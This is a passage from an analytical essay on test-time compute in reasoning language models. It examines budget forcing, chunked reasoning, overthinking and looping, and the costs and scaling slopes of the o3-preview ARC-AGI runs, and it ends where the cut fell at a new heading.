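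He then tested the other half of budget forcing. For s1, accuracy stayed roughly level over the first three "Waits", rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth, as the model switched back and forth between answers to the same problem. For four other models he averaged over two or three runs of the 30 problems:

| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Answers unchanged by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
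| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 82.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

The largest gain in the table is three correct answers out of 90. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's output, gained nothing. After the second "Wait", it repeated its previous response word for word more than half the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 87% of cases. Making the sampling more random reduced the repetition but also considerably lowered the accuracy of most of the models.

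These experiments are small and have gaps. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ignored the instruction to stop and answer, so Wu left it out of the tests with a limit, which therefore include no model from the R1 family. He also interrupted the other models more harshly than s1, with a new system prompt that forbade any further reasoning. He added the "Waits" in a new request containing the whole conversation, so a model that had already answered saw its finished answer followed by "Wait", which may have encouraged it to repeat itself. Wu's claim that training on long chains of thought makes no difference means only that the curve rises with or without it. The training raised the curve a lot, since s1 scores 50% where the model it came from scores about 13%.

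Still, a curve that ends at the model's natural length doesn't show what more thinking would add. It may also start too low. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gets its 13% with answers that rarely exceed 1,024 tokens, while s1, which is the same model with extra training, drops towards zero at the shortest limits. Interrupting a model after 500 tokens gives a poor estimate of how well it would do if it were told in advance that it had 500 tokens. If OpenAI drew o1's curve by cutting chains short, its slope may be unreliable for the same reason.

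Two kinds of evidence would answer the objection. One is a curve whose accuracy at short thinking lengths comes from a model that has learned to work within short budgets. The other is a gain over the accuracy a model reaches when its thinking length isn't controlled, measured over enough runs to distinguish the gain from noise.

### A fairer low end

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, give the most detailed curves of accuracy against a forced thinking budget. They ran s1 and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model on AIME 2024 at every budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100, cutting off reasoning that ran over and adding "Wait" when it ended early. When the models had to answer every question, accuracy rose consistently with the budget, and the two models improved at about the same rate.

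They also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its answer. As the budget grew, R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers rose, even as it found new ones. The two models differed more under a different scoring rule, in which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains and the model may decline to answer. When the models had to be highly confident to answer, R1-32B scored much better than s1 at the larger budgets. The extra tokens therefore helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, an effect that accuracy alone doesn't show. But this also fits Wu's account, because a model that has to answer halfway through a calculation is guessing, and its confidence should be low. The budgets are also short for these models. In *The Markovian Thinker*, a much smaller member of the R1 family averages roughly 17,000 tokens on the same problems before heavy forcing,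 so most of the range up to 8,000 probably lies below R1-32B's natural length too.

Training can considerably raise accuracy at short thinking lengths. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts a requested length in the prompt and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model both for answering correctly and for keeping to that length. The resulting model's accuracy rises smoothly with the number of tokens, and it does better than s1's budget forcing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters beats GPT-4o when both write chains of the same length. A small model can evidently learn to reason briefly, but interrupting a model that would otherwise write at length does not bring out this ability.

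*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) compares models trained with several kinds of length reward, using budget forcing at 500 to 8,000 tokens. A variant of L1 trained on varying budgets performed best when the budget was very tight. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains models on randomly drawn thinking budgets, so that a chain of thought is rewarded for being useful wherever it ends. Its models beat one trained with DeepSeek's algorithm by a large margin. Drawing short and long budgets equally often during training gave the best results when the models were tested at small budgets, but the mix of training budgets made little difference at large ones.

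Accuracy at short thinking lengths, and therefore the slope of the curve, depends on training choices that hardly affect accuracy at long ones. Suppose a model scores 60% at 8,000 tokens and 10% when it is cut off at 500. The gain is 2.60 in log-odds. If a model trained for short budgets scores 20% at 500 tokens and the same 60% at 8,000, the gain is 1.79, almost a third less. Converting the first curve into training compute would overstate the value of longer thinking, because part of the gain comes from no longer cutting the model off.

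*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that models largely ignore a thinking budget stated in the prompt if they have not been trained on such instructions.

### Beyond the natural stopping point

The evidence on forcing a model to keep thinking is mostly discouraging. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether budget forcing would work on models trained with reinforcement learning. Aghajohari and colleagues tried it on three sizes of R1-Distill, which learned from the output of such a model. Whenever a chain of thought ended before reaching its 32,000-token budget, they cut it where the model started to conclude, added "Wait" and let the model continue, up to 20 times.

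They also tried another way of extending the thinking, called Delethink. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens as usual. The software then clears the context and restarts the model with the question, the first hundred tokens of its thinking and the last 4,000. The model writes another 4,000, and the cycle repeats. The context never holds more than about 8,000 tokens of reasoning, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the chain rather than to its square. The table gives accuracy on AIME, averaged over 128 runs, for models with no additional training.

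| Model and test | One ordinary chain | With "Wait" | In chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.3% | 24.6% | 37.2% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 23.6% | 19.9% | 29.5% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 54.4% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 40.5% | 35.1% | 47.1% |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 52.5% |

Adding "Wait" lowered the two smaller models' scores by 3.7 to 5.4 points and made little difference to the largest model's. The drops are far larger than the noise across 128 runs, unlike s1's gain of two problems. In one failure that shows how this happens, the 1.5B model solved a geometry problem correctly in 9,287 tokens. It still had the right answer after two "Waits", but the third led it to reopen steps it had already settled, and it finished with a wrong answer.

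Chunking the same models raised accuracy in most rows, by as much as ten points. Forcing extra length on an untrained model can therefore work, but the method matters a great deal. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model with only a little preceding text is less likely to produce the marker that ends its thinking, so it continues without being prompted. "Wait" is added after the model has reached a conclusion and prompts it to question that conclusion. However, each method increased compute in a different way, so the columns may not involve equal numbers of tokens.

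### Length learned in training

A model can also learn its thinking length through reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did. Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B on mathematics problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, once with a limit of 24,000 tokens and once with a limit of 8,000. A correct answer earned a reward only if it arrived within the limit. Both models improved as they used more of their budget and stopped improving at about their training limit, which is unsurprising because they had learned to finish by then.

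*Budget Internalization* takes Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, and trains it further with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens. The model becomes more accurate near that limit and its responses get shorter, but larger budgets no longer help it much, and forcing it to write more does not restore the earlier gains from longer thinking. The paper concludes that training compressed the reasoning itself and did not just teach the model to stop sooner. But part of the gain at short budgets may come simply from answering on time, since forcing the original model to do so also raised its accuracy for the same number of tokens, without any training.

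Training can also make a model better at using a larger token budget. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a small proof-of-concept trial that followed the R1-Zero recipe, but with a token budget in each prompt and a penalty for missing it. The researchers tried several versions of the penalty. One tolerated a deviation of 600 tokens at first and narrowed this to 100 as training went on. With that version, the model kept to its budget better and was more accurate when given a larger budget. None of the other versions made accuracy rise with the budget.

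The longest chains come from Delethink, a method that trains models to reason in chunks. When Aghajohari and colleagues used it to train R1-Distill-1.5B, also up to 24,000 tokens, the model matched or beat the ordinarily trained one at that budget. It kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary model stayed flat. They drew these curves by trimming finished chains to each budget, so the results below 24,000 tokens are open to Wu's objection, but those above are not, because there the model exceeds its accuracy at the full training length.

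To see where the gains came from, they sampled 128 responses to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and plotted each problem's accuracy against its average thinking length, for both ordinary and chunked chains. Several problems that the model rarely solved with ordinary chains, most visibly numbers 1, 8 and 20, were solved reliably when it could think for longer in chunks. Accuracy on others did not change. This is better evidence than an average over the whole test, because comparing each problem with itself keeps differences in difficulty from being mistaken for effects of thinking length. It also fits the view that a benchmark is a mixture of problems, only some of which benefit from longer thinking.

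It is less clear that the per-problem results show the benefit of training. The main text cites them for the model trained in chunks, but the caption mentions only R1-Distill-1.5B with the chunking procedure, which could mean the model before that training. The difference matters because chunking can raise accuracy even in a model that wasn't trained with it. When applied to the model trained in the ordinary way with 24,000 tokens, it added nearly four points on AIME 2025, almost as much as all of that model's reinforcement learning had added.

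In a last run, Aghajohari and colleagues raised the chunk-trained model's training limit to 96,000 tokens and trained it for another 150 steps. The model reached 49% on AIME 2024 with chains that averaged 36,000 tokens. It matched or beat its predecessor even when the predecessor had a budget of 128,000 tokens, so the additional training had an effect that a larger budget alone did not. But the researchers also switched to harder training problems, and without a run on those problems at the old limit, it is unknown how much of the improvement came from training at greater length.

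## When does thinking longer stop helping?

Even on a logarithmic axis, the line of accuracy against thinking tokens eventually flattens, and on some tests accuracy falls at the largest budgets. This may happen because the remaining problems are beyond the model, because the model has started repeating itself, or because the experimenter has pushed it past the lengths it learned to handle in training, and the chart alone doesn't show which.

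### Early plateaus on easy tests

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19 open models on five tests. Each model answered every question once, with no limit on length except its context window, and the researchers estimated the FLOP used, including attention. On each test, accuracy first climbs with the logarithm of compute and then levels off. It levels off below 10^16 FLOP per question on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but at much higher compute on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond.

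Nearly every point on these charts is a different model, so the plateau could partly reflect how the models differ in size and training. The exception is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that Prucs and colleagues ran at three effort settings.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
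| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

Raising effort from medium to high didn't improve scores on the two easier tests but added seven correct answers on the 30 AIME problems. These are single runs, but the officially reported AIME scores also rise, from 72.1% to 91.7%. None of the 19 models scored above 96.0% on MATH-500, where so little room for improvement remained that flat scores are poor evidence that longer thinking has stopped helping.

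Where the plateau starts also depends on the model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports how well models pick the right dictionary sense of a word. GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% at low effort and 95.6% at its highest setting, while Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* measures more directly when a model has thought enough. The researchers took chains of thought that ended in a correct answer, cut them after each successive step and made the model answer immediately. They counted every step after the first correct forced answer as redundant. By this measure, 69% of R1's steps on MATH-500 were redundant, as were about 91% of QwQ's and Qwen3's. Even on the hardest MATH-500 problems, the figure was between 46% and 85% for the four models tested. These figures are probably too high, because a forced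 answer can be right by luck and wrong again at the next cut. The researchers attribute the redundancy to the training reward, which depends on the final answer and not on length, and so doesn't penalize extra steps.

### A peak near 12,000 tokens

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which more thinking starts to hurt. They used budget forcing on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They tested s1 and a model they call DeepSeek-R1-32B, which must be the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, since R1 itself is about twenty times larger.

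| Budget (tokens) | R1-Distill-32B | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Zhou and colleagues stress that each extra 500 tokens adds less accuracy than the last. This is true of any logarithmic curve, so the gain from each doubling is more informative. R1-Distill-32B gained 8.7 points between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, 7.3 between 4,000 and 8,000, and only 1.1 between 8,000 and 16,000. Its accuracy therefore grows roughly logarithmically only up to around 8,000 tokens.

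The fall after 12,000 tokens is much less certain. It is 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points, which is narrower than the 1.7 points that one problem is worth. They also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer per problem. Every score should therefore be a multiple of 1/60, but none of the scores in the table is.

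To see what lies beneath the averages, they recorded the answer to each problem at each budget and counted the changes. They call a change from wrong to right a positive flip and a change from right to wrong a negative flip. This is a useful thing to track, because a flat stretch of the curve can hide many gains and an equal number of losses. Over any range of budgets,

change in the number of correct answers = positive flips − negative flips

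They count more negative flips than positive ones from about 7,000 tokens onwards, which conflicts with their accuracy figures. From 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, they count 43 positive flips and 61 negative ones, which should have lowered accuracy, but it rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. Their results on GPQA Diamond are more consistent. Accuracy peaks at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens, about where negative flips overtake positive ones, and falls to 53.1% with 16,000.

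The researchers also read 80 of the AIME chains in which the model gave up a correct answer. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In 16, it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the other 10, its output became repetitive and unfocused. Models evidently do abandon correct answers, but the flip counts are too unreliable to show how often.

R1-Distill-32B's scores are also suspiciously low, and decoding at temperature 0 is a likely reason. The 14-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 60.9% on the same two years of AIME when Aghajohari and colleagues let it think normally, five points above the larger model's peak here.

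### Runs that never finish

Thinking longer doesn't help a model that is stuck in a loop. DeepSeek advises users not to run the R1 models at temperature 0, because they tend to repeat themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on the same two years of AIME. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30 consecutive words or word-pieces at least 20 times. At low temperature, R1-Distill-32B looped in 37% of its responses and the 1.5-billion-parameter version in 76%.

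Models trained on another model's output loop far more than their teachers do. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to the student copying its teacher imperfectly. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and returns to an earlier step 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the useful step from four other plausible ones, training splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Returning to the earlier step is then the most likely choice, at 30%, so the student makes it every time at temperature 0.

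In one example, the researchers cut off a student's chain just before it began to loop and had the teacher continue it. The teacher made substantial progress, so the loop was due to the student's weakness, not the chain's length. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the students' chains were still longer than the teacher's.

Looping probably also explains much of what Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) found in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0 on 200 AIME problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. In 113 runs the model finished thinking before the limit, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those answers were right. The other 87 runs reached the limit, and only 11.5% of them were right. On AIME 2025, the model finished thinking on 11 problems and got them all right,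 but got the 19 unfinished ones wrong.

Oladri and colleagues conclude that more compute cannot rescue the unfinished runs, but a ceiling of 10,000 tokens is too low to establish this. An even smaller R1-Distill model averages roughly 17,000 tokens on AIME problems, so some of the 87 runs may just have needed more tokens. Oladri and colleagues also cite Pipis and colleagues as evidence that loops occur at standard settings, but that study found that the loops largely disappear at higher temperatures. Oladri and colleagues leave a comparison at the recommended temperature of about 0.6 to future work.

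They also report that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 is flat from a budget of just 256 thinking tokens. There are several reasons to doubt such an early plateau:

- The limit covered only the text between the thinking markers. When the software closed the thinking, the model could go on working in its visible answer, up to 10,000 tokens in total.
- The scores without a budget were low, at 74.0% on GSM8K and 62.5% on MATH-500. A newer R1 distillation with 8 billion parameters scored 93.9% and 92.2% in the runs by Prucs and colleagues.
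- For MATH-500, the confidence interval for the start of the plateau runs from 256 to 4,096 tokens, which is the whole range of budgets they tried.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports a stricter test on the full R1. The test cut off the model's thinking at budgets between 64 and 1,024 tokens and then allowed only 16 tokens for the answer. Without a budget, R1 averages 1,388 tokens on GSM8K. Cutting nearly half of that output lost little accuracy, so the plateau still comes early, at around 700 tokens.

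### Are long attempts wrong because they are long?

The same researchers tested whether R1 can think too long even when it isn't forced to continue. They sampled 50 chains for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, let R1 stop by itself within a 32,000-token limit, and sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell, and so did average accuracy over all 30. In multiplication, R1 was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with numbers of more than twelve, whatever the length of the chain. For numbers in between, accuracy again rose with length and then fell.

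Budget forcing and distillation can't explain this pattern, because the model was the full R1 and it stopped by itself. But even among chains for the same problem, length can be a result of going wrong rather than the cause. Suppose 60% of attempts begin with the right approach and finish correctly after 5,000 tokens. The other 40% begin with a wrong approach, start over, and finish after 10,000 tokens, half of them correctly. The short attempts are then 100% accurate and the long ones 50%, so longer thinking looks harmful. But stopping every attempt at 5,000 tokens would lower overall accuracy from 80% to 60%.

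The researchers suggest two ways in which the longest chains fail. R1 may start on a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer and then reject it while checking. Thinking longer hurts only in the second case, and sorting chains by length doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers warn against taking the result as evidence against test-time scaling. A later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is less careful and cites the result among the evidence for a consistent "inverse U-shaped performance curve".

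Other results have the same weakness. Prucs and colleagues found that almost all the models they tested spent more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, which is what would happen if models kept searching when stuck. To rule out an effect of budget forcing, Zhou and colleagues examined 312 chains that ran past 8,000 tokens without it. Accuracy fell with length in these too, but the longer chains came mostly from harder problems, so we would expect accuracy to fall anyway. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports that R1's accuracy on MATH-500 drops sharply in the group with the longest chains, but it capped every chain at 8,192 tokens, so many in that group may have been unfinished.

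Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed more of the selection effect by sampling 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and pairing a short attempt with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A second language model checked, with the numbers hidden, that the plans matched. In the unpaired samples from Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but within the pairs it was about zero. Across all the independently trained reasoning models, the longer attempt was only half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500. For R1-Distill models, the longer attempt was about two points more accurate, and the extra tokens in the winning attempts more often contained checks of the work.

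This is good evidence that writing more does little harm in itself. It does not measure the effect of switching plans, which might lead a model to solve a hard problem or to abandon a correct solution.

### Overthinking, or a side effect of forcing?

If long reasoning itself does harm, accuracy should fall whichever way the reasoning is extended. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of extending it on R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.6. They made the models reconsider up to 100 times or more on five tests. When they simply added "Wait", average accuracy peaked at two extra thoughts and then declined. At the peak, it was 6.9% above the smaller model's normal score and 9.0% above the larger one's.

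Metel and colleagues then let each new thought draw directly only on the question, the first attempt and the shortest of the later thoughts. The decline disappeared. With a limit of 100 extra thoughts or with no limit, accuracy was 13.7% above normal for the smaller model and more than 9.5% above for the larger one. This suggests that the accumulated text was causing the damage, and it agrees with the gains that Aghajohari and colleagues got from making similar models think in chunks. But keeping the shortest thought may also help partly by discarding attempts that went wrong. The change did not restore the straight line, since the smaller model's accuracy stayed within the same narrow band from six extra thoughts onwards. Metel and colleagues ran each question only once per setting.

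*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also gives some evidence that longer reasoning can itself reduce accuracy. But the researchers had to design tasks to show this effect, because models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks when they reasoned for longer. So most of the reported decline on mathematics tests probably comes from small or distilled models, temperature 0 and repeated "Waits", and a smaller part from models abandoning correct answers.

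Frontier models allow a fairer test, because users can raise the effort setting without interrupting or prolonging a chain. In several results from 2026, accuracy was still rising at high settings:

- *Exstill* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese developer Z.ai for its model GLM-5.3 on the company's own coding benchmark. The score rose from 31.4% with about 50,000 output tokens per task to 34.5% with about 75,000. That is a slope of about 0.8 in log-odds per tenfold increase, well beyond the lengths at which the distilled models levelled off.
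- In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgement in AI agents that run experiments, Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.
- In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 3.40 out of five tasks at low effort and all five at high effort. In a harder variant it went from 1.25 to 4.90.

*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, has the clearest exception to the pattern that more thinking improves accuracy. On the same 200 questions, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Even Sol got worse on one type of apparatus, where it answered seven of ten questions correctly at low effort and five at high effort. The researchers suggest that a model may look at more details at high effort, misread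 some of them and then reason from the mistake. On another visual test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a nearly hundredfold increase in cost raised GPT-5.5's accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

Some accuracy losses at high effort come only from the token limit. One part of *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked each question in two equivalent forms with a budget of 24,000 tokens. Of the answers the model finished, 100.0% were right in one form and 99.6% in the other. Counting unfinished answers as failures lowered these scores to 87.0% and 79.1%. *SciResearch-Eval* had the same problem with Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and reran the affected tasks with twice the budget.

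Models can also fail without running out of tokens. On the largest problems in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4 at high effort finished every answer, but it got only 65.0% of the equivalent questions right, compared with 94.0% of the originals. None of these frontier tests tracks individual answers as effort rises, so it remains unknown how often thinking longer leads current models to abandon a correct answer.

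## What did the high-cost ARC-AGI runs buy?

In December 2024, OpenAI had ARC Prize test an unreleased version of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, once with a modest amount of compute and once with about 172 times as much. At OpenAI's prices, the larger run cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. The model and the puzzles were the same both times, so comparing the two scores shows how much the extra inference compute helped. OpenAI later released a different model under the name o3, and ARC Prize now calls the one it tested o3-preview.

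Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Even with the larger amount of compute, o3-preview failed some puzzles that people find easy. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) describes one in which the solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle the line crosses.

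### Six attempts or 1,024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished to detect overfitting, and for 400 public ones. A sample is one attempt at one puzzle. The last column is the total tokens divided by the number of puzzles and the number of samples per puzzle.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
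|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,300 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 |

On the semi-private puzzles, samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra compute went into generating about 170 times as many samples. The time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so many of the samples probably ran in parallel.

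The token counts in the public rows don't fit the stated ratio of 172. At that ratio, the larger run would have used 19.1 billion tokens, about twice the number in the table. The figures would agree if the larger run had made 512 attempts per puzzle, or had covered only half the puzzles, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, so the semi-private results are safer to use.

Ord described the length of the larger run's output in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. Each attempt was about 137 pages long, and the 1,024 attempts at one puzzle totaled about 43 million words, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

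François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and wrote its account of the test, had another explanation for the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle. He suggested, while making clear that he was speculating, that o3 searches through possible chains of thought and backtracks from dead ends, with a second model judging which chains are promising. The token counts are compatible with such a search within each attempt, but they aren't evidence that the larger run searched further per attempt than the smaller one.

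### The return on 172 times the compute

The score on the semi-private puzzles rose by 11.8 percentage points, or 0.81 in log-odds. A factor of 172 is 2.24 tenfold increases, so

gain per tenfold increase = 0.81 / 2.24 = 0.36

This slope of 0.36 is about a quarter of the slope in the o1 chart for AIME, and slightly more than the slope of 0.30 that o1 got from majority voting on AIME. The slope on the public puzzles is also 0.36 if compute rose 172-fold, or 0.42 if the token counts are right. At the price ARC Prize now uses, the larger semi-private run cost about $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per extra puzzle.

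The comparison with the o1 chart is loose because ARC-AGI is a very different test from AIME and because the scores cover different ranges. The o1 curve ran from about 20% to about 80%, while o3-preview started at 75.7%. Log-odds account for a ceiling at 100%, but the real ceiling may be lower. If o3-preview could not solve 8 of the 100 puzzles at any budget, the slope over the other 92 would be 0.64.

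We also don't know how the system chose its answers from 1,024 attempts. It may have taken the most common answer or used a model to score the candidates. Either method could easily have missed a correct answer that appeared in only a few attempts, so the slope partly reflects the quality of the selection method. A perfect selector would have solved every task that had at least one correct attempt. The share of such tasks, called coverage, could be well above 87.5%.

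### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for the released o3 than for o3-preview. The released model solved 41% of the semi-private puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort, it returned no answer for seven puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong.

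High effort returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles. Of those, 82% were right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles it answered tended to be the easier ones. If the missing answers were counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%. On puzzles that both settings solved, high effort consistently used more tokens than medium effort to reach the same answer.

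The gap between 75.7% and 53% has several possible causes, so it can't be attributed to any one of them. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that users could not buy as much test-time compute as o3-preview had used. OpenAI also tuned the new model for chat and product use, and did not train it directly on ARC-AGI.

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set. o1 had no such tuning, which makes the two models hard to compare. ARC Prize had no version of o3-preview without this training to compare it with, so the effect on the score is unknown. The training matters less for the gain from 6 to 1,024 samples, because both runs used the same trained model.

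The released models also allow a better comparison between longer thinking and more attempts, since an effort setting changes how much a model thinks. ARC Prize gives costs at each setting for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that it introduced in March 2025. Moving from low to medium effort there multiplied o3's cost by 2.1 and o4-mini's by 4.6. If costs rose by the same factors on the original puzzles, the slopes there are

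- o3, from 41% to 53%: 1.5 in log-odds per tenfold increase in cost
- o4-mini, from 21% to 42%: also 1.5

With 100 puzzles, each score could easily be several points off. This error affects o3's slope most, because its cost only doubled. Still, the slopes are close to the 1.39 on the o1 chart and about four times the slope o3-preview got from extra attempts on the same set of puzzles. The gap between longer thinking and voting was similar for o1 on AIME.

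### Three prices for the same tokens

Published estimates of the larger run's cost range from about $3,000 to more than $30,000 per puzzle for the same number of tokens. OpenAI did not sell o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to use other models' prices, and it has twice changed which prices it uses.

| Price per million tokens | In use from | Six samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
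| $60 | December 2024 | $20 | $3,420 |
| $600 | March 2025 | $201 | $34,200 |
| $80 | December 2025 | $27 | $4,560 |

The first price, $60 per million tokens, comes from a figure that Willison recorded on the day of the announcement. The six-sample run on the public puzzles cost $6,677 and used 111 million tokens. ARC Prize did not publish a cost for the larger run at the time, so Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 to get about $1.15 million for the 400 public puzzles. At $60 per million, the token count published for that run gives only half as much, $570,000, because of the mismatch in the public rows.

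In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing its cost estimates on the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. This raised the estimates tenfold, from about $3,000 to nearly $30,000 per task according to Tom's Guide. The current estimate uses the price of o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens.

One row of ARC Prize's table still seems to use the old price. It lists the six-sample run on the public puzzles at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, which works out to $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle. This makes the larger public run appear to cost only 11 times as much as the smaller one, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

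The six-sample semi-private run costs $2,010 at the first price, $20,100 at the second and $2,680 at the third, so the choice of price affects whether it qualifies for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. None of these prices shows what the run cost OpenAI, and we can't calculate the FLOP without knowing the size of the model. The token counts are the most reliable measure of how much more compute the larger run used.

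### A better model or a bigger budget?

Chollet called o3-preview's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although language models had improved greatly on other tests. In his view, earlier models store many small programs, apply whichever one a prompt calls for, and fail at unfamiliar puzzles because no stored program fits. He thought that o3 could combine stored pieces into a new program by writing it out as a chain of thought. He argued that the change was qualitative and that GPT-4 could not have matched the result with any amount of extra compute.

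Some other results from the time make ARC-AGI look easier to solve with more compute. Greenblatt had already reached 43% with GPT-4o by sampling 2,048 programs per puzzle. Chollet reported that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's public competition could score 81% on the competition's private puzzles. But these systems relied on methods built for the puzzles, and ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark with Greenblatt's method would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

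In his Forethought article, Ord read the same chart mainly as a record of spending on inference, and he objected to treating the rise from o1's 32% to o3-preview's 88% as three months of progress. The six-sample run used more than ten times the inference compute of o1 at its lowest setting, and the 1,024-sample run used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI's tuning on the puzzles presumably raised the scores too.

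Ord's reading clearly fits the rise from 75.7% to 87.5%, where only the number of attempts changed. The earlier rise, from o1 to the six-sample run's 75.7%, is harder to explain. The released o1's lowest score on ARC Prize's chart was 25%. If o1 had improved on ARC-AGI at the rate of its AIME curve, reaching 75.7% would have taken about 40 times the compute. o3-preview used more than ten times the compute, so the better model and the practice on similar puzzles would together account for a factor of at most about four. This is consistent with the threefold gap Ord later measured between o1 and o3 on AIME.

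However, this assumes that o1 could have kept improving, and it may have levelled off well before 75%. ARC Prize noted in 2025 that systems producing a single, ordinary chain of thought tended to level off at around 30% on the original puzzles. If o1 had the same limit, longer thinking would not have been enough to reach 75%, and Chollet was right that the model had changed in an important way. Running o1 with ten or forty times its usual compute would have settled the question, but the chart included no such result.

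### From $4,560 to 52 cents

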